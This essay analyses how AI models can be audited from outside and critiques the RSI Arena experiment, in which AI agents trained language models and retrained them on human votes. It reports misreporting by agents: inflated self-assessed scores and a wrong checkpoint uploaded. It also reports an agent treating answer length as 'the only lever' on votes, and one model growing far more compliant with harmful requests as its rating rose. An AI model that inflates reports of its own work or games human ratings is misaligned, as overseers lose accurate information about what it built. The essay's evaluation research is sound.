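Tests that only send questions to a model can be cheap. Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared Llama services for less than a dollar per comparison, and Facchini's much larger audit needed 248,400 requests but no special access. Permission may be a bigger obstacle than money for these tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose legally protecting good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, possibly only if testers publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer.

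Auditing a model through questions alone has limits, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* argues for the case of detecting a substituted model. Training logs, saved checkpoints and reward details could explain a change, but they are much riskier to share. Pilcrow's logs contain customers' code, and a competitor could use a stolen checkpoint to copy the product. Supervised access on the company's own machines reduces those risks, but it takes staff time and requires the auditor to trust those machines.

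A small company could reasonably object to giving outsiders that much access for every update. It could instead let them run question-based tests continuously, using their own questions, with the right to publish the results. If those tests showed drift beyond the agreed tolerance, the outsiders could inspect the logs and checkpoints from the period when it began.

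## The RSI Arena experiment, a feedback loop tested in two rounds

An experiment from autumn 2026 lets outsiders examine a feedback loop unusually closely. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model, asked people to compare the models, and gave each agent the comparisons to train a second version. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The researchers report that feedback from people "helped most agents", but their published figures support that claim only weakly.

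### Ten agents and one base model

Each agent was a leading model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in software that let it write code and start training jobs. All ten began with the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion weights and had never learned to end an answer. In the first round, each agent had up to six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 for its own running costs. No person chose the training data or wrote the training code. The instructions were to build the strongest possible model, with no mention of safety.

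People, some of them at a conference in San Francisco, then compared the models on a website. Each visitor wrote a question, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and voted for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Each agent received the accepted comparisons that involved its own model (between 213 and 276), including both answers and the vote. It had three more days, 500 processor hours and $150 to improve its model, and people then rated the results in a second round of voting.

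The old and new versions never competed directly. Instead, both rounds included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's own finished version of the same base model, which stayed the same throughout. Huang and colleagues measured each model's progress by how much it closed the gap to NVIDIA Instruct:

change = (new version − NVIDIA Instruct, second round) − (old version − NVIDIA Instruct, first round)

### From votes to ratings

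The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers, and they dropped every vote from browsers that mostly failed this check. They also removed what they call noisy votes. They then left battles in which the models could search the web out of the ratings, following LMArena, a large public site for comparing models. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes differently in search battles.

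| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 1,685 | 1,444 |
| Votes accepted | 1,291 | 1,319 |
| Votes used in the ratings | 795 | 1,096 |

The ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best fits everyone's votes:

ln(odds that A beats B) = (A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 174 + sum of (style weight × style difference)

Ties and "both are bad" votes count as half a win for each side. Ratings average 1,000 in each round. If two answers have the same style, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes, and one with a 28-point lead should win 54%.

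### Adjusting for answer style

The last part of the formula is there because people tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The method comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It covers four features: length and the numbers of headings, list items and bold phrases. For length, the style difference is:

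(A's length − B's length) ÷ (A's length + B's length)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers express these differences in standard deviations and estimate the weights from each round's votes separately.

The adjustment can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding, because a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested a fuller version of the adjustment on about 127,000 French votes. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but they found no evidence that the new ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings. In their data, varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than length was, but it isn't one of RSI Arena's four features.

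The choice matters a great deal for the highest-rated models. In the second round, the adjusted ratings put the Astra-trained model level with NVIDIA Instruct. But in 65 extra direct battles between the two, voters chose NVIDIA Instruct 39 times and the Astra-trained model 18 times.

### Ratings before and after retraining

The table gives the adjusted ratings with their 95% intervals. The last column repeats the comparison with the unadjusted ratings.

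| Model trained by | First round | Second round | Change relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Change without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 (815–952) | 1,019 (974–1,065) | +172 | +305 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 (885–983) | 992 (948–1,036) | +98 | +91 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 (955–1,046) | 1,030 (992–1,067) | +68 | +97 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 (892–988) | 958 (901–1,017) | +60 | +55 |
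| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 (935–1,024) | 986 (948–1,022) | +45 | +48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 (992–1,087) | 1,008 (969–1,046) | +10 | +7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 (979–1,070) | 993 (957–1,032) | +9 | −15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 (1,040–1,154) | 1,061 (1,026–1,099) | +6 | −72 |
| Kimi K3 | 982 (937–1,026) | 929 (884–971) | −13 | +15 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 (983–1,067) | 971 (925–1,018) | −14 | −1 |
| NVIDIA Instruct, unchanged | 1,094 (990–1,200) | 1,054 (1,004–1,102) | | |

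Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median change across all ten was 28 points. Without the style adjustment, seven improved and the median change was 32 points. The Astra-trained model, whose typical answer had become much shorter, lost 72 points on the unadjusted score.

### Could eight of ten be luck?

If retraining had no effect and each model were equally likely to gain or lose, at least eight of the ten would move in the same direction about 11% of the time (2 × 56 ÷ 1,024). That is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

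The true figure is much worse, because the ten results all depend on the same two ratings of NVIDIA Instruct and so aren't independent. The Grok-trained model, for example, counts as improved even though its rating fell by 30 points, because NVIDIA Instruct's fell by 40. NVIDIA Instruct joined the first round only on the third day, so its rating there is the least certain in the table. If luck had made that rating ten points too high, only five models would really have improved. Judging by the width of the interval, one or two votes could have made that difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that eight or more models would appear to improve about a third of the time even if none had really changed.

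The average improvement of 44 points across the ten other models reflects only the fall in NVIDIA Instruct's rating, although that model did not change between rounds. Because the ratings in each round average 1,000, its 40-point fall must raise the other ten by 4 points on average, which narrows their average gap to it by 44. Combining the intervals for NVIDIA Instruct's two ratings puts the average improvement anywhere between about −80 and +170 points.

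Taken individually, only the DeepSeek-trained model's gain is clear, with an interval of very roughly +30 to +310 points. Even that gain would not be clear after correcting for testing ten models. But the model also rose from last place to fourth, and comparing it with the other agents' models doesn't depend on NVIDIA Instruct, so it very probably did improve.

Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, because a model with an unlucky first round will tend to do better in the second, whatever its agent does. The four models furthest behind NVIDIA Instruct in the first round all gained at least 45 points. Luck would produce this pattern, but we would also expect it if weak models have more faults that are easy to fix.

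### Feedback or three more days of training?

Even if the improvement were certain, the experiment would not show that feedback caused it. The agents also got more time and computing power, and no comparison group received these without the votes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the comparisons "do not isolate the effect of human feedback".

MiniMax M3.1 Flash had its 200-odd comparisons but didn't train on them. Instead, it trained its model on the model's own answers to public questions, and the model gained 68 points, the third-largest improvement. This shows that a gain of that size doesn't require training on votes. The case is only a crude, unplanned control, because it involves a single agent that chose its own method and may still have read the comparisons.

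Besides votes, each comparison included a rival model's answer, and several agents trained on whichever answer had won. An agent with a weak model could therefore improve it by copying better models, perhaps including NVIDIA Instruct itself. The votes would have helped identify the good answers, but an automatic judge might have picked many of the same ones.

### Changes that the ratings did not show

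The next table gives two other measures. Harmful compliance is the score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. A judge model rates how much useful help each answer gives, and lower scores are safer.

| Model trained by | Use of the comparisons | Median answer, tokens | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Copied preferred answers | 61 → 508 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Copied preferred answers | 326 → 322 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
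| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | Not used in training | 342 → 460 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Copied preferred answers | 269 → 375 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learned from pairs | 358 → 382 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Learned from pairs | 454 → 401 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Copied preferred answers | 523 → 414 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote answers | 519 → 305 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Learned from pairs | 394 → 468 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
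| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Learned from pairs | 335 → 322 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

The DeepSeek-trained model's typical answer became eight times as long. Many of its first-round answers had been too short to be useful, so the added length was probably a real improvement as well as a change of style. Its agent also wrote a new system prompt and changed the sampling settings, so the new weights may account for only part of the change. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. But length can't explain every gain, because the Step-trained model gained 98 points with answers about as long as before.

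The MiniMax-trained model's harmful compliance rose from 2.6 to 24.5, far more than chance in the choice of requests would explain. That model didn't train on the votes, so the rise isn't evidence that training on human approval makes models less safe. Among the nine models that did train on them, harmful compliance rose by at most half a point, and in three cases it fell by 7 points or more. The MiniMax result does show that a model's human rating can rise while its safety gets much worse.

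The MiMo-trained model drifted in another way that voters could easily have missed. Its accuracy on BBQ, a test with questions that invite social stereotypes, fell from 84.7% to 56.5% as it became more likely to name a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. The cause is unclear because the agent that trained the model combined votes with other training data.

Huang and colleagues also ran 16 tests of ability. For 12 of them, they expressed each model's score as a share of the distance from the base model to NVIDIA Instruct. The median change was 2% of that distance, and changes on these tests were not clearly related to changes in human ratings (a correlation of −0.19). With ten models, a correlation weaker than about 0.65 can't be distinguished from chance, so a moderate relationship could still exist.

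The MiniMax-trained model's score fell furthest, by 18 points, partly because it stopped ending answers in the required form. On one science test, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the line that the scoring program reads, up from 80. This change in formatting looked like a loss of knowledge, as did the change in GPT-4's code formatting in 2023.

### Different voters and discarded votes

Using NVIDIA Instruct as a common reference would correct for the difference between rounds if the second group of voters was harder to please, but not if they asked different kinds of question. NVIDIA Instruct is far better than most of the agents' models at competition mathematics, so if the second round had fewer hard maths questions, most of the agents' models would have seemed to catch up with it.

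The voting seems to have changed between the rounds. One standard deviation of extra length added about 29 rating points in the first round and 68 in the second, although the difference could be chance. Bold text helped a model in the first round but made no difference in the second. People also asked different questions in the two rounds, which changed the length of NVIDIA Instruct's typical answer. The conference may have brought in many AI researchers for the first round, and the second opened after three more days of training.

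The filters removed 23% of the votes in the first round and 9% in the second. A minimum voting time based on reading both answers is reasonable, but it is stricter for long answers. If people who vote at a glance tend to pick the longer answer, removing their votes makes length seem less important, and this effect could be larger in the first round because more votes were removed. The remaining voters do seem to have paid attention, since they passed 261 of 269 checks in which one answer was off-topic. Publishing the ratings with and without the discarded votes would be the simplest way to show whether the filters affected the result.

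The intervals are also computed as if every battle were independent, although one visitor could vote many times. The report doesn't give the number of voters. If each visitor had cast ten votes, with a correlation of 0.1 between those votes, the intervals would need to be almost 40% wider.

### One retraining round

Cursor's loop can retrain its model every five hours, whereas each agent here retrained once with human feedback, from one base model, so the result can't show whether gains would continue, stop or reverse over more rounds. An agent can lengthen answers that are too short, but it can't make them eight times as long every round. Once the obvious faults are fixed, votes may depend more on style. One agent already chose its checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

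None of the nine models trained on votes became much more willing to help with harmful requests, but a half-point rise like the GLM-trained model's would matter if it happened a hundred times.

### What outsiders can check

Huang and colleagues released the checkpoints that the agents submitted, which few companies do. Anyone can rerun the safety tests, write new questions for both versions of a model, or find out when during training a behaviour changed. To reproduce the results, they would also need each model's system prompt and settings.

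Anyone measuring drift from these models should also check which version they have. Grok 4.7 uploaded an earlier model instead of its final one to its first-round repository, so someone who used that copy would measure drift from the wrong starting point. The agents' descriptions of their models contain other mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave its first model 98.89 out of 100 on its own tests, while the researchers found that the model had covered 41% of the distance to NVIDIA Instruct.

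With the checkpoints, the same voters could also compare each model's old and new versions blind, which is the most obvious missing test. Detecting an average gain of 28 points would take about 1,200 decisive votes, roughly as many as each round collected. About 40 would be enough to confirm a gain as large as the DeepSeek-trained model's. Neither test would need NVIDIA Instruct, but they would show only whether the models improved, not whether feedback caused the improvement.

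### Separating feedback from extra training

To find the reason, researchers could start from each agent's first-round model and retrain copies of it with the same time and budget:

| Arm | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Extra training | No comparisons |
| Scrambled votes | The same questions and answers, with a coin flip deciding each winner |
| Real votes | The same questions and answers, with the actual votes |

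Comparing the first two arms would measure the value of seeing real questions and other models' answers, and comparing the last two would measure what people's judgements add.

Scrambled votes are necessary because training can help even when the feedback carries no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model's answers to maths problems at random. Its accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 13.7 percentage points across 16 runs. The effect was much smaller at an earlier stage of the same model's training, so researchers can't assume its size in advance.

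*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used a similar control. Pairs of identical models received the same rewards, but in each pair only one model's rewards depended on its own answers. That model later learned a new task faster in every pair. An ordinary evaluation might not reveal this difference, so a study of feedback loops could also test how well each copy learns in the next round.

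The copies and the first-round models should all compete at the same time before the same voters. If differences between arms varied as much as the ten changes in RSI Arena, detecting a 28-point effect would take about 34 runs per arm, or three or four for each agent. Three arms would cost roughly $100,000 at the experiment's average costs. Collecting enough votes may be harder, since rating that many models as precisely as before would take about 11,000 votes, ten times as many as the second-round ratings used.

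The researchers should also run the safety tests on every copy. If harmful compliance rose as often in the copies trained without comparisons as in the others, the extra training would be a more likely cause than the votes.
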